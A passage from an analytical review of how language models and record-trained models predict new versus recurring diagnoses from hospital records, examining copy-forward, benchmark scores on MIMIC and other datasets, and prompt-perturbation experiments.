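Wornow and colleagues found that the records were more repetitive than a large collection of Wikipedia articles, especially in runs of three or four events. They chart how repetition rates vary across patients but give no average for each group, and many patients have no repetition because their records are so short. But the average patient in their dataset has 1,364 events, of which 237 are distinct, so each distinct event appears about six times on average. These events include laboratory tests and medicines as well as diagnoses, and the rate for diagnoses alone could be quite different.

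Wornow and colleagues attribute the repetition partly to copy-forward, in which staff carry information from one visit's documentation into the next. They say staff do this because of liability, documentation requirements, billing and other administrative processes. They rely on earlier studies for this explanation because the repetition rate does not show why an event recurs. A hypertension code counts the same whether a doctor treated the patient's blood pressure again or someone copied an old list. The researchers acknowledge that a better measure would separate meaningful repetition from the rest.

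Copy-forward, where staff copy an old diagnosis into the next visit's codes, makes over-prediction harder to define, because the usual scoring rules count a prediction of that diagnosis as correct even if the patient has recovered. Copying also makes diagnoses recur more often in the data, so the training loss favours more repetition. A model trained on such records could therefore be well calibrated at a hospital that copies heavily but over-predict old diagnoses at one that does not.

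Wornow and colleagues also found that models trained on patient records did worse on patients with more repetitive records. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0), so lower is better. Across 14 prediction tasks, their best model scored 0.0605 on the least repetitive quarter of patients and 0.0746 on the most repetitive quarter. This is not clear evidence that repetition harms prediction, because patients with repetitive records may be sicker, and Brier scores usually get worse as outcomes become more common. For example, a model that correctly gives every patient a 5% risk scores 0.0475, but if the correct risk is 10%, the score rises to 0.09.

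### What a perfect forecaster would list

The earlier example of a fixed-length list gave every old diagnosis the same chance of returning. New diagnoses can be at just as great a disadvantage when those chances vary widely. Suppose a patient has twelve past diagnoses, whose chances of returning rise in even steps from 30% to 80%, and a hundred possible new ones, each with a 5% chance of appearing. Suppose also that the model estimates all these probabilities exactly.

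On average, 6.6 of the old diagnoses will return and 5 new ones will appear, so about 43% of the diagnoses at the next visit will be new. If the new diagnoses are independent, the chance that at least one appears is over 99%. Yet a list of the ten most probable diagnoses contains no new ones. The tenth is an old diagnosis with a 39% chance of returning, which is almost eight times the chance of any new diagnosis appearing.

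This list will contain about six correct predictions on average. If the model replaced the bottom five entries with new diagnoses, it would lose 2.4 correct predictions and gain 0.25. A developer who wanted the highest overall score would not make that change, but a doctor who already knows about the patient's old illnesses might.

How a model chooses its answer also matters, because the same correct probabilities can produce answers that look heavily biased or not biased at all. If the model always picks the most probable diagnosis, it starts with one already in the record. If it picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, it chooses a new diagnosis 43% of the time.

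The new diagnoses stay off the list because nothing in the record makes any one of them stand out. If a blood test raised the chance of heart failure from 5% to 45%, heart failure would enter the top ten. Removing the old diagnoses would make room for ten new ones, but without better information the model could only guess. On average, it would find 0.5 of the 5 new diagnoses, or 10%. A model can therefore miss new diagnoses because the record contains little information about the future, because the model is faulty, or both.

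### Rival explanations

Several other explanations could account for some or all of the repetition. They are compatible with each other and with copying from the prompt, but they predict different experimental results:

| Possible cause | What should happen if it matters |
|---|---|
| The model has had no training on how patients' illnesses follow one another | The same model predicts new diagnoses better after training on patient histories |
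| Category names are easier to copy than to recall | A full list of category names helps, even with no hint about which are likely |
| The instructions are ambiguous | Asking for continuing and new diagnoses separately changes the answers |
| Token probabilities are poor estimates of disease probability | The model also misjudges risk in patients with no recorded history |

**Training on illness sequences.** Medical textbooks explain that diabetes can damage the kidneys, but they seldom give the chance that a particular patient's next admission will include kidney disease. Training on patient histories could supply that information, but in Gao and colleagues' tests it was not enough by itself to predict new diseases well. They tested predictions of seven diseases two years ahead in patients who did not yet have them. RAVEN, which was trained on hospital records, had an average AUROC of 0.780,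 against 0.659 for MedGemma-27B, a prompted medical language model. A standard next-token model that they trained on the same records as RAVEN scored only 0.642.

The weaker record-trained model in that comparison learned by predicting the next token, which is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' argument, but the two models also make predictions differently, and that could explain the gap. RAVEN scores each disease in one step, while the next-token model simulates 64 possible futures for each patient and counts how often the disease appears. Like other onset tests, this one also doesn't measure whether either model over-predicts old diagnoses.

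Models may favour recorded diagnoses partly because their names are easier to copy than to recall. CCS categories often have awkward names, such as "Deficiency and other anemia" and "Peripheral and visceral atherosclerosis". If a patient has had the diagnosis before, the prompt may contain the exact name. Otherwise, the model has to recall it or use another phrase, which the scoring program may not recognise. The difference compounds over a long name. A model that gives each of five tokens a probability of 0.99 when copying will produce the full name 95% of the time. If the probability is 0.8 when recalling, the figure falls to 33%, even though the model may be just as confident about the illness.

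Recall is still possible, since Qwen3 named three categories in the earlier case study that were not among the patient's printed past diagnoses. Zhang and colleagues also found that a list of candidates greatly improved the prediction of new diagnoses, but a record-trained model had chosen the candidates, so the list supplied information about risk as well as names. Even a complete list without risk information would leave some doubt, because it would put every category name in the prompt, and contextual entrainment would then favour new diagnoses as well as old ones. To separate the two explanations, researchers could accept any wording for a diagnosis and have a doctor match the answers to categories.

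Models may repeat diagnoses because their instructions are ambiguous. A request to predict the diagnoses at the next visit can reasonably mean "list everything the doctor will record", which includes old chronic illnesses, or "tell me what is likely to go wrong next". A model that follows the first meaning will correctly repeat many diagnoses. This could explain a list full of diabetes and hypertension, but it is a less convincing explanation for predicting influenza again after the patient has recovered. Researchers can easily test this explanation by rewording the question and running the same model on the same patients.

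**Token probabilities and disease risk.** A language model's probability for "heart failure" is the probability that those words come next in the text, which is different from the patient's risk of heart failure. The model may split its probability between "heart failure", "congestive heart failure" and "CHF", for example, so each phrase can have a low probability even when their combined probability is high. If one of these phrases is already in the record, the model may put most of its probability on that phrase. The old diagnosis would then rank above an equally likely new one whose probability is split between several names.

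Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, tested how well such probabilities measure risk. (This is not the Gao who led the work on RAVEN.) They studied 660 hospital patients, whose charts doctors had reviewed for sepsis, arrhythmia and congestive heart failure. They gave two open models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama3-70B-chat, each patient's age, vital signs and laboratory results as text. They asked whether the patient had each condition, with "A" for yes and "B" for no, and converted the models' scores for the two letters into a probability.

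The probabilities predicted no better than guessing, with an average AUROC of 0.499. The models gave common and rare conditions nearly the same probability, always between 0.323 and 0.337, although the actual rates were 43% for sepsis, 16% for arrhythmia and 11% for heart failure. Asking the models to state a percentage in words gave an average AUROC of 0.509, which is also close to guessing.

The models did contain useful information about the patients. Gao, Myers and colleagues trained a conventional classifier on the numbers that each model computes internally as it processes the text. For sepsis, this classifier did nearly as well as one trained directly on the original measurements. The problem was at least partly in how the models turned this information into predictions, so a model could have information that points to a new illness and still rank that illness badly.

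Both models are old, and they answered questions about patients' present conditions rather than forecasting the next visit. The patients' descriptions also contained no past diagnoses, so the models had none to repeat. The study therefore shows that token probabilities can be badly wrong without any copying, but poor probabilities alone don't explain why a model's errors would favour old diagnoses over new ones. That would also require something that makes diagnoses already in the record more probable, such as entrainment or a name that the model can copy.

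## Benchmarks on hospital records

Zhang and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that language models miss new diagnoses. They used hospital records from MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV to compare two prompted language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, with seven models trained on those records. They used 70% of the patients for training, 10% for tuning and 20% for testing, and kept each patient's visits together so that no trained model learned from a test patient. They repeated each experiment on five different splits of the data.

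In the main results, the record-trained models were trained on only 5% of the training data, or about 190 patients in MIMIC-III and 2,800 in MIMIC-IV if the 5% refers to the training group. These models also represented each item in a record with just 16 numbers. Neither limit affected the language models, which had no training on the task and received the patient's record in a prompt.

The table gives precision@10 as a percentage.

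| Model | MIMIC-III, all diagnoses | MIMIC-III, novel | MIMIC-IV, all diagnoses | MIMIC-IV, novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B, prompted) | 41.19 | 2.22 | 38.32 | 6.13 |
| Qwen3 (8B, prompted) | 47.03 | 2.76 | 50.42 | 6.36 |
| RETAIN | 38.69 | 16.41 | 43.19 | 14.03 |
| StageNet | 35.70 | 20.39 | 37.69 | 13.10 |
| TRANS | 38.60 | 18.39 | 36.00 | 14.35 |
| CGL | 38.98 | 20.39 | 32.48 | 14.54 |
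| HiTANet | 34.94 | 19.61 | 27.34 | 10.88 |
| BoxCare | 39.91 | 17.56 | 34.61 | 14.21 |
| BoxLM | 45.44 | 16.51 | 43.02 | 15.08 |

Qwen3 has the highest overall score on both datasets, but the two language models have the lowest scores on novel diagnoses. The record-trained models score about six to nine times as high as the language models on novel diagnoses in MIMIC-III, and about twice as high in MIMIC-IV. Both gaps are far larger than the variation between the five runs.

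Some of the record-trained models show a milder version of the same trade-off. On MIMIC-III, BoxLM scores best of the seven overall but nearly worst on novel diagnoses. StageNet ties for best on novel diagnoses but is nearly worst overall. This pattern disappears on MIMIC-IV, where BoxLM does well both overall and on novel diagnoses.

The evidence for Qwen3's overall lead is weaker than the evidence for its weakness on novel diagnoses. With lists of twenty instead of ten, BoxLM scores higher than Qwen3 on MIMIC-III, 51.46 to 48.61. More training data might also help the record-trained models. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Memorize and Rank*, used the same two databases and found the opposite result on overall prediction. They trained Llama 2 on patient histories in the ordinary way, and its recall@20 was almost 20 percentage points below that of the best specialised model. They also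 found that GPT-4 scored far below models trained on the task. GPT-4 could name the right ICD-9 code for only 45% of definitions, so it may have lost points on coding as well as on medicine.

### What copying and guessing would score

Qwen3's accuracy@10 on MIMIC-III was 32.73%. An average visit has 12.08 diagnosis categories, so Qwen3 predicted about four of them correctly. The dataset averages that Zhang and colleagues report allow a rough estimate of how a rule that copies earlier diagnoses would compare.

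Suppose a patient has had one earlier visit, with 12.08 categories, and a rule picks ten of them at random. The rule's score depends on how many of the 12.08 categories return, so the table covers both readings of the published averages described earlier.

| | If half are new | If a fifth are new |
|---|---|---|
| Old diagnoses that return | 5.9 | 9.6 |
| Correct predictions from ten random old diagnoses | 4.9 | 8.0 |
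| Ratio of predicted to actual repeats, if all ten predictions are old | 1.7 | 1.0 |

On either reading, random copying finds more diagnoses than Qwen3 did. Random copying would do worse for patients with longer histories, because there would be more old diagnoses to choose from, but the average patient in this dataset has only 2.60 visits in total. Qwen3's overall lead is therefore not evidence of any skill beyond copying, and neither are the results of the record-trained models, which found between three and four diagnoses per visit. The second reading is hard to believe, because random copying would then find about twice as many diagnoses as any of these models.

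The last row of the table is relevant to whether Qwen3 has a persistence bias in the strict sense. Zhang and colleagues say only that most of the language models' predictions were old diagnoses. If half of the diagnoses are new, a list of ten old ones would over-predict repeats by 70%, but a list with six old ones out of ten would fit their description and almost exactly match the number that return. Their results show that the language models find few novel diagnoses, but not whether they predict too many old ones.

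MIMIC-III has 285 diagnosis categories, so a patient with 12 old ones has 273 that would be new. Ten random picks from those 273 would find 3.7% of the novel diagnoses on average, more than Qwen3 (2.54%) or Llama 3.1 (2.19%) found. Even a little medical knowledge should beat random guessing, so a lack of knowledge can't explain these scores. Something else must have filled places in the models' lists, such as old diagnoses or names that the scoring program didn't recognise. The models may also have given short answers. On MIMIC-IV, extending Llama's list from ten places to twenty raised its overall accuracy only from 31.22% to 33.82%, while RETAIN's rose from 31.49% to 45.60%.

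### Could every model list old diagnoses?

EviCare had to leave old diagnoses out of its list in the novel test. For the other models, Zhang and colleagues say only that a prediction counts as correct if the diagnosis appears at the next visit and at no earlier one. They don't say whether those models could include old diagnoses in their lists.

The scores themselves offer a clue. In a well-ordered list of novel diagnoses, the first five places should contain more correct answers than the next five, because the most likely diagnoses come first. Subtracting accuracy@5 from accuracy@10 gives the contribution of the next five places:

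| Share of novel diagnoses found on MIMIC-III | Places 1 to 5 | Places 6 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| EviCare with BoxLM (old diagnoses excluded) | 14.48% | 7.57% |
| Qwen3 | 0.68% | 1.86% |
| StageNet | 8.76% | 10.51% |

As expected, EviCare found more novel diagnoses in the first half of its list than in the second. Qwen3 found more in the second half, as would happen if old diagnoses filled most of the top places. Six of the seven record-trained models also found more in the second half, though the difference was much smaller. This suggests that they could list old diagnoses too. If so, the comparison between language models and record-trained models was fair, but EviCare had an advantage over both.

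The evidence that old diagnoses crowd out new ones is weaker on MIMIC-IV. Qwen3 found 4.36% of novel diagnoses in its first five predictions and 3.17% in the next five, so less crowding out may have occurred. Its score across all ten was also far above the roughly 1.2% that random guessing would achieve among 842 categories.

Part of that better score may come from old illnesses that look new after the hospital switched to ICD-10. Zhang and colleagues don't separate out patients whose records span the switch, so this remains a guess.

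The prompt may also have caused errors. If the plain language models received only the record of the most recent visit, as EviCare did in the novel test, they could have predicted an illness as new when it was already recorded at an earlier visit.

A record-trained model also has the advantage of learning which diagnoses are common at this hospital. Even 190 patients are enough to show that anaemia and high blood pressure are among the most common. A rule that listed the ten most common diagnoses the patient had not yet had might do fairly well on the novel test. Without that rule as a baseline, it is unclear whether the record-trained models predict new illnesses from a patient's history or mainly from how often the hospital codes each diagnosis.

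### The same gap without a language model

Qu and Färber found a large gap between old and new diagnoses in a system with no language model. Their method, Risk Horizons, places the codes for diagnoses, procedures and medicines in a geometric space. Codes lie close together if the coding system groups them or if one tends to accompany or follow the other in patients' records. The method then represents the patient's latest visit as a few points in this space and ranks nearby codes as candidates for the next visit. A language model can then reorder the candidates, but the results below don't include that step.

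| MIMIC-IV | Share of next-visit entries that are new | Recall on repeated entries | Recall on new entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses | 71.8% | 0.646 | 0.084 |
| Procedures | 86.6% | 0.707 | 0.171 |
| Medicines | 33.9% | 0.854 | 0.339 |

The system found about 65% of the diagnoses that recurred and 8% of the new ones. This gap is unsurprising because the system ranks codes partly by their distance from the latest visit, and that visit's own codes probably lie nearby.

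Qu and Färber don't give the length of the lists behind these figures. Weighting the two recalls by how common repeated and new diagnoses are gives an overall recall of 0.282 × 0.646 + 0.718 × 0.084 = 0.24. The same system's recall@10 for all diagnoses is 0.195, so the lists may have been longer than ten. Longer lists would raise both recalls, so the 0.084 isn't directly comparable with Qwen3's 2.54%. Risk Horizons also predicted from thousands of full ICD codes, while Qwen3 predicted from 285 categories.

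Copy-last's recall@10 on diagnoses was 0.190, almost as high as that of Risk Horizons. Copy-last can find only repeated diagnoses, which make up 28.2% of the total, so it must have found about two-thirds of those repeats (0.190 / 0.282 = 0.67). Risk Horizons ordered its list better, with an nDCG@10 of 0.392 against 0.303 for copy-last.

Copy-last, which repeats the last visit, also beat four of the six record-trained models in the comparison, at least on this dataset and with full ICD codes. The four included GRAM (2017), which scored 0.093, and BEHRT (2020), which scored 0.149. RETAIN (2016) scored slightly higher than copy-last at 0.220, and Med-BERT had the best score of the six at 0.249.

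The result was different on eICU, a second intensive care database, where copy-last scored 0.273 on diagnoses and five record-trained models scored between 0.335 and 0.505. But a visit in eICU has only 3.58 diagnoses on average, so copy-last usually left more than half of its ten places empty. The other models could fill all ten without lowering their scores, because recall doesn't penalise wrong predictions. A fairer rule would copy the last visit and fill the remaining places with the most common diagnoses.

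Some new diagnoses cannot be predicted from a patient's past records alone. Qu and Färber describe a patient with chronic kidney disease and a history of cancer who fell at home. At the next visit, doctors recorded a broken facial bone, shock from loss of fluid and acute cardiac complications, along with chronic kidney disease. The system had predicted acute kidney failure, hypertensive chronic kidney disease, obesity and atrial fibrillation, and its recall on diagnoses was zero. No model could have predicted the fall from the earlier visits. Exact matching also contributed to the zero score, because the system did predict a form of chronic kidney disease, but under a different code from the one the hospital used.

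Difficulty with new diagnoses is therefore not unique to language models. The scores on MIMIC-III suggest that language models have an additional weakness, but it remains unclear whether they do and what causes it.

### An old heart attack in a compressed history

Recall on new diagnoses doesn't measure what a model predicted instead. *ReLMem* includes a case in which a language model wrongly predicted that a past acute illness would return. The patient, described earlier, had 15 visits and a heart attack at visit 10. The model was Qwen3-8B, this time trained on next-visit prediction. One version read the whole history, and the other read a compressed memory with 1,024 slots, which the system updated after each visit without rereading earlier records.

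The compressed version predicted an acute myocardial infarction (a heart attack) at the next visit, but doctors did not record one. The full-history version didn't make this mistake. Compression may have preserved the fact of the earlier heart attack but lost its date or the evidence that it was over. The ICD system has a separate category for an old myocardial infarction, so a model can carry this history forward without predicting a new attack.

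The same compression also helped predict the next visit, which had eleven diagnosis categories. The full-history version listed five, all correct. The compressed version listed seven and got six right, including diabetes and depressive disorder, which the full-history version missed. Copy-last would also have missed depressive disorder, which had appeared at earlier visits but not at the last one.

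Neither version predicted too many old diagnoses overall. At least nine of the eleven categories at the next visit had appeared before, and the compressed version listed at most seven old ones. Both versions missed anaemia, which doctors had recorded at the previous visit. The heart attack is a clear example of the error that persistence bias refers to, but the model otherwise predicted too few repeats.

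It is also a single case. Across 300 test patients, the two versions had similar F1 scores (36.30 with the full history and 35.43 with the compressed one). F1 balances missed diagnoses against false ones. *ReLMem* doesn't report how often either version wrongly repeated an acute illness, so we don't know whether compression makes this error more common.

### Scoring new conditions separately

Before *EviCare*, Kraljevic, Au Yeung and colleagues (2024) scored new and recurring conditions separately for two of their own models, Foresight and Foresight 2, in *Large Language Models for Medical Forecasting*. Both models predict the next medical concept in a patient's timeline, such as a disorder or a drug. Software extracts these concepts from doctors' notes and puts them in order. Foresight was trained from scratch on the concepts alone. Foresight 2 is an existing language model with 7 billion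 parameters, either Mistral or Llama 2, further trained on timelines that also keep the text around each concept.

The table gives results on MIMIC-III for disorders when each model makes one prediction and has 30 days for it to come true.

| | Precision, new | Recall, new | Precision, recurring | Recall, recurring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Foresight 2 (Mistral) | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

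Both models predict recurring disorders better than new ones, but Foresight 2's recall on new disorders is more than twice Foresight's. A language model trained on patient records can evidently do well on this test, which counts against the idea that language models are inherently unable to predict new conditions.

However, the test is easier than forecasting a future visit, because the next concept in a timeline often comes from the same hospital stay. Foresight 2 also predicts each concept after reading the text before it, which can include the beginning of the sentence that names the disorder. When Kraljevic and colleagues removed this text, performance fell by an average of 40%, so some of the model's success may come from completing a doctor's sentence. The researchers also deleted any concept that a patient's notes mention only once, treating it as a probable extraction error. This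 removed some brief illnesses, which are likely to be among the hardest to predict.

A second test by Kraljevic and colleagues is closer to forecasting. They took 535 patients who developed at least five new disorders in a month, gave each model each patient's earlier timeline, and asked for the five disorders the patient was most at risk of. Foresight 2 had further training on this task, while GPT-4-turbo and three medical language models did not.

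| Model | At least one correct | At least three correct | Patients with an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight 2 (Mistral) | 90% | 33% | 535 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 65% | 11% | 472 |
| BioMistral | 44% | 6% | 288 |
| MedAlpaca | 39% | 2% | 319 |
| MEDITRON | 34% | 4% | 351 |

Differences in wording can't explain this gap, because Kraljevic and colleagues used GPT-4-turbo to match predictions to the true disorders, told it to accept synonyms and similar diseases, and had a clinician check the method. The prompted models therefore had trouble predicting new disorders, although one of them, GPT-4-turbo, made at least one correct prediction for most patients.

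The models may still have used some of their five answers on old diagnoses. They were asked for disorders a patient is "at risk for", which doesn't clearly exclude old ones, but the answer key contained only new disorders. The models also answered for different groups of patients, because some timelines were too long for them and they refused to answer for others.

Training on records is the most obvious difference between Foresight 2 and the prompted models, and this test suggests that it matters more than size. Foresight 2 has 7 billion parameters, compared with MEDITRON's 70 billion. But the test can't separate what Foresight 2 learned about how illnesses develop from what it learned about the notes and habits of one hospital.

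### A different hospital and a newer model

In *CPS-Net (Collaborating Physicians in Silico Network)*, Assadi Shalmani, Khani and colleagues (2026) tested a more recent language model, DeepSeek-flash, on records from Froedtert Hospital in Wisconsin. Their full system combines DeepSeek-flash with 41 models trained on patient records, but they also tested the language model alone. For comparison, they trained a single model on the records of 72,000 patients.

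Each of the 3,000 test cases was a patient's record cut off just before the last appearance of any code from a chosen group of diseases. The models had to predict that code.

| | First answer correct | Correct code in top five | First answer or a close equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-flash alone | 12.7% | 37.23% | 68.73% |
| Single record-trained model | 19.2% | 47.20% | 73.81% |

The last column counts a prediction as correct if two researchers judged that it named the same clinical condition in the right specialty. The difference between the models is proportionally much smaller in that column, so DeepSeek-flash often predicted the right condition but gave the wrong code. Exact matching therefore underestimates a prompted model's performance.

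The design makes the result hard to apply to persistence bias. Assadi Shalmani and colleagues chose the last occurrence of a code, so many of the answers are repeats. In their worked example, a 67-year-old woman has atherosclerotic heart disease in her record, and the correct answer is that same diagnosis. A model that repeats old diagnoses should have an advantage here, yet DeepSeek-flash did worse than the record-trained model. But her record contains 3,580 events and several chronic illnesses, and a model that copies from it must still pick the illness a doctor will code next. The researchers don't score new and repeated diagnoses separately, so DeepSeek-flash could be weak at predicting either kind.

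The same omission affects their analysis of errors by the full system. When the system's first answer was wrong, the predicted code appeared later in the patient's record 53.08% of the time. Assadi Shalmani and colleagues interpret this as the system detecting emerging disease, but repetition is a simpler explanation for at least some of these cases. If a patient has had hypertension for years, a wrong prediction of hypertension will almost certainly match a code recorded at a later visit. Counting only codes that were absent from the earlier record would distinguish emerging disease from repetition.

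None of the benchmarks in this section gives separate scores on new and repeated diagnoses for a leading commercial model of 2026. The clearest evidence of the problem comes from versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters each. Qu and Färber provide weak evidence that larger models do better overall. They gave several language models a patient's latest visit and a list of 80 common candidates. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters reached a recall@10 of 0.112 on diagnoses, well below copy-last's 0.190, while Llama 3.3 with 70 billion reached 0.196. They didn't score new and repeated diagnoses separately either, so the larger model may have found more new diagnoses or only repeated old ones more accurately.

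The choice of patients also limits the findings. Repeating earlier diagnoses is unusually accurate for people who return to hospital, because many have chronic illnesses. It would produce fewer correct predictions and more false ones in family practice, where more patients have short records and passing illnesses.

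## Experiments that change what a model has seen of a patient's past

Some experiments keep the patient's present condition fixed and change only what the model has seen of the patient's past, so any change in the prediction is caused by that history. Benchmarks can't isolate this effect because the models they compare differ in several ways at once.

A model can get a patient's history from the prompt or from its training data. If the history is in the prompt, researchers can alter it and run the same model again. If the patient's earlier records were in the training data, they can affect a prediction even when the prompt doesn't mention them, because training on them changed the model's weights. Testing this effect takes at least two models, one trained with the patient's records and one without.

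### An earlier risk estimate in the prompt

Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, gave Qwen3-8B measurements from intensive care patients in MIMIC-IV and asked how likely each patient was to need a ventilator within 24 hours. The prompt also included an estimate of the same risk from earlier in the stay, which they set to 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% while leaving the current measurements unchanged. Across 4,574 cases, raising the earlier estimate from 10% to 90% raised the new one by 26.2 percentage points on average. In a second group of patients, for whom the model estimated the risk of needing drugs to support blood pressure, the increase was 24.5 points.

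The earlier estimate must have caused these changes, because nothing else differed. It is less clear how far the model should have moved. A doctor who hears that a colleague put the risk at 90% six hours ago might reasonably assume that the colleague knew something the chart doesn't show. Here the researchers had chosen the number, so it carried no information, but the prompt presented it as a real assessment. The model also had little else to go on, since its AUROC without any earlier estimate was 0.545, barely better than guessing.

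Zeng and Zhang report that a misleading number (90% for a patient who did not need the ventilator, or 10% for one who did) increased the average error by 0.262 compared with a helpful one. This is the same 26.2-point result in another form, because for any patient the difference in error between the two prompts equals the difference between the two estimates.

In another version of the experiment, the earlier estimate was the model's own. Qwen3-8B's predictions became less accurate in 46.2% of cases and more accurate in 30.3%. But its estimates rose by 9.5 points on average, and at least half of the true answers were "no", so a general upward drift may explain some of the lost accuracy. All eight models compared, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, had average errors 0.4 to 3.6 points larger when given their earlier estimates. The increase was smaller for larger versions of Qwen3 and Mistral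 than for smaller ones, but slightly greater for the larger MedGemma.

Warning Qwen3-8B in the prompt that the earlier assessment could be wrong or out of date reduced the pull towards that assessment by only 1.3 points, and the average error went up slightly.

In another experiment, Zeng and Zhang kept the earlier estimate fixed and changed the patient's breathing measurements. Strong signs of deterioration raised the new estimate by 45.2 points, while matching signs of improvement lowered it by 25.6. Part of the difference arose because most estimates had more room to rise than to fall, but some of it remained after a correction for this. If models treat diagnoses the same way, they would be slow to drop an illness after the record shows that the patient has recovered. That is a guess, because none of these prompts changed a past diagnosis. An estimate from a few hours ago is also a direct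 answer to the question the model is asked, unlike an influenza code from last year.

### An old note copied into the current one

Koo (2025), in *Towards Robust and Fair Next Visit Diagnosis Prediction under Noisy Clinical Notes*, altered patients' histories in a test of next-visit diagnosis prediction. Koo gave Gemini-2.0-Flash and GPT-4o-mini the discharge summaries of 8,000 MIMIC-IV patients and scored the models' predictions on 46 broad diagnosis categories. One version of the test imitated copy-forward by pasting an earlier note verbatim into the current one.

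Copying the note made almost no difference. Recall@10 went from 0.479 to 0.480 for Gemini and from 0.363 to 0.361 for GPT-4o-mini. This is some evidence against the idea that each extra mention of an old illness makes a model more likely to predict it. But Koo doesn't score new and repeated diagnoses separately, so the overall figures might not show a shift from one to the other. The copied note was also already in the prompt, so the experiment only changed how often the old diagnoses appeared. Deleting them would be a stronger test.

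Individual answers can also change while averages stay stable. Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, divided 1,050 published case reports into single observations and showed nine models one observation at a time. After each one, the model could wait for more or end the case by choosing one of ten diagnoses. In one experiment, the researchers inserted either a repeat of earlier evidence or irrelevant text. Neither gives a doctor new information, yet the model's next response differed between the two versions in 5.5% to 34.4% of comparisons.

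### Misleading and reordered evidence

An old diagnosis that no longer matters may affect a model much as misleading evidence does. For 318 of their cases, Feng and colleagues wrote weak and strong versions of an extra observation that pointed to a wrong diagnosis. When placed early in the case, the strong version reduced final accuracy by up to 26.7 percentage points compared with the weak one. The model still gave the wrong diagnosis a raised probability after seeing all the genuine evidence. The misleading observation shifted probability towards the wrong answer even when the researchers added it after the evidence was already sufficient.

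Feng and colleagues also reordered the evidence without changing its content, and between 29.0% and 52.9% of outcomes changed, depending on the model. Much of this may be because models answered too soon. Qwen3-8B chose a diagnosis before the evidence was sufficient in 99.1% of cases, so reordering changed which facts it had seen when it answered. When a model waited long enough to see the same facts in both versions, it gave the ten diagnoses similar probabilities, although the final outcomes still often differed.

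Three other studies changed background information and also found an effect:

- *DynamicDx* (2026), a test of diagnosis from video, reversed some of the patient's answers about their history and kept the video and questions the same. With 80% of the answers reversed, every model became less accurate. A doctor would probably do worse too, so this shows that the models use the history but not that they rely on it too much.
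- *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* tested six models on 1,273 exam cases with a simulated patient. Accuracy fell markedly when the patient's side of the conversation reflected a cognitive bias. An ordinary conversation changed accuracy by no more than 6 points.
- *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (2026) found that removing irrelevant details about the skin from a hernia case could move a model away from skin diseases and allergies and back towards hernia.

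These findings make it plausible that an irrelevant past illness could distort a prediction. They also suggest that the distortion is not specific to past illnesses, since a rash or a patient's opinion can have a similar effect.

### A cough that began before the drug

A model that reads a patient's history also has to work out what happened first. Peter Farag, an internal medicine physician, wrote a short test of this and shared the first results on LinkedIn. *The Cough That Broke 12 LLMs* (Polevikov, 2026) describes the test and a later repeat.

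In Farag's prompt, a woman with asthma and recent weight gain started coughing two months ago. She later saw her doctor for a routine check, forgot to mention the cough, and left with a prescription for enalapril, a blood pressure drug that can cause a dry cough. The model has to identify what triggered the cough, asking questions until it is confident. Enalapril can't be the trigger, because the cough came first. In September 2025, all eight models that Farag tried named it as the trigger. When he tried 13 models in March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right every time, Grok 4.20 was right in some of its 40 runs, and the other eleven were always wrong.

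Blaming enalapril is clearly a mistake, but the rest of the scoring is questionable. Farag's correct answer is reflux without heartburn, which doesn't follow from the prompt. A model that blamed asthma would have the order of events right and still fail. The test also had no control version in which the woman took enalapril first, and a single vignette is little evidence of how often models make this kind of error.

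It is also not an example of persistence bias, because the models chose a well-known side effect of the newest item in the story. A model that favoured past diagnoses might well have chosen asthma, which the woman had been diagnosed with before and which is a common cause of coughing.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MedEinst*, tested for errors of this type on a much larger scale. They built 5,383 pairs of cases that share most details but differ in the deciding evidence, and therefore in the diagnosis. Among pairs where a model gets the first case right, their "bias trap rate" is the share in which it wrongly repeats that diagnosis for the second. Chen and colleagues describe the rates as severe even for leading models. But the first case isn't part of the second patient's history, so the model fails because the second case still looks typical of the wrong disease, not because anyone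 diagnosed that disease before.

Anchoring, the tendency to stick with an early or familiar idea, affects doctors too and can make a model miss the return of an old illness. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) describes a patient taking co-trimoxazole and valaciclovir. The model inferred HIV from these two drugs and settled on Kaposi sarcoma, a cancer associated with HIV. Doctors also prescribe both drugs after chemotherapy, and the more likely diagnosis was a lymphoma that had come back. In another case, a model kept diagnosing an infection through three rounds of evidence and never identified a relapsed bone marrow disease.

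### A lean towards "healthy"

In *SUP-MIMIC*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 language models 448 clinical indicators from the first 24 hours of a patient's intensive care stay and asked whether the patient had a particular one of 200 diseases. All 13 did much better on patients without the disease, the opposite of what would happen if language models simply diagnosed too much. The table shows five of them.

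| Model | Correct when the disease is present | Correct when it is absent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.0% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 48.0% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 36.4% | 79.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35.0% | 74.8% |
| Mistral (7B) | 22.7% | 69.2% |

This lean toward "no" depends partly on the confidence threshold for answering "yes". Yu and colleagues used a default threshold of 0.5. Lowering it to between 0.43 and 0.48, where missed cases and false alarms balance, raised the share of sick patients identified by 10 to 15 percentage points. The diagnosis codes also cover the whole stay, so some diseases may have left no trace in the first day's measurements.

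SUP-MIMIC mainly tests models on contradictory evidence, using pairs of real patients. In one task, the two patients have similar measurements but only one has the disease. GPT-4o was right about 67.7% of the individual patients but about both members of only 36.6% of the pairs. In the other task, both patients have the disease but their measurements are very different. The published pair scores for this task can't all be correct. Mistral's, for example, is 28.0%, compared with 15.6% for individual patients, but the pair score can't be the higher of the two because a pair counts as correct only when both answers are right.

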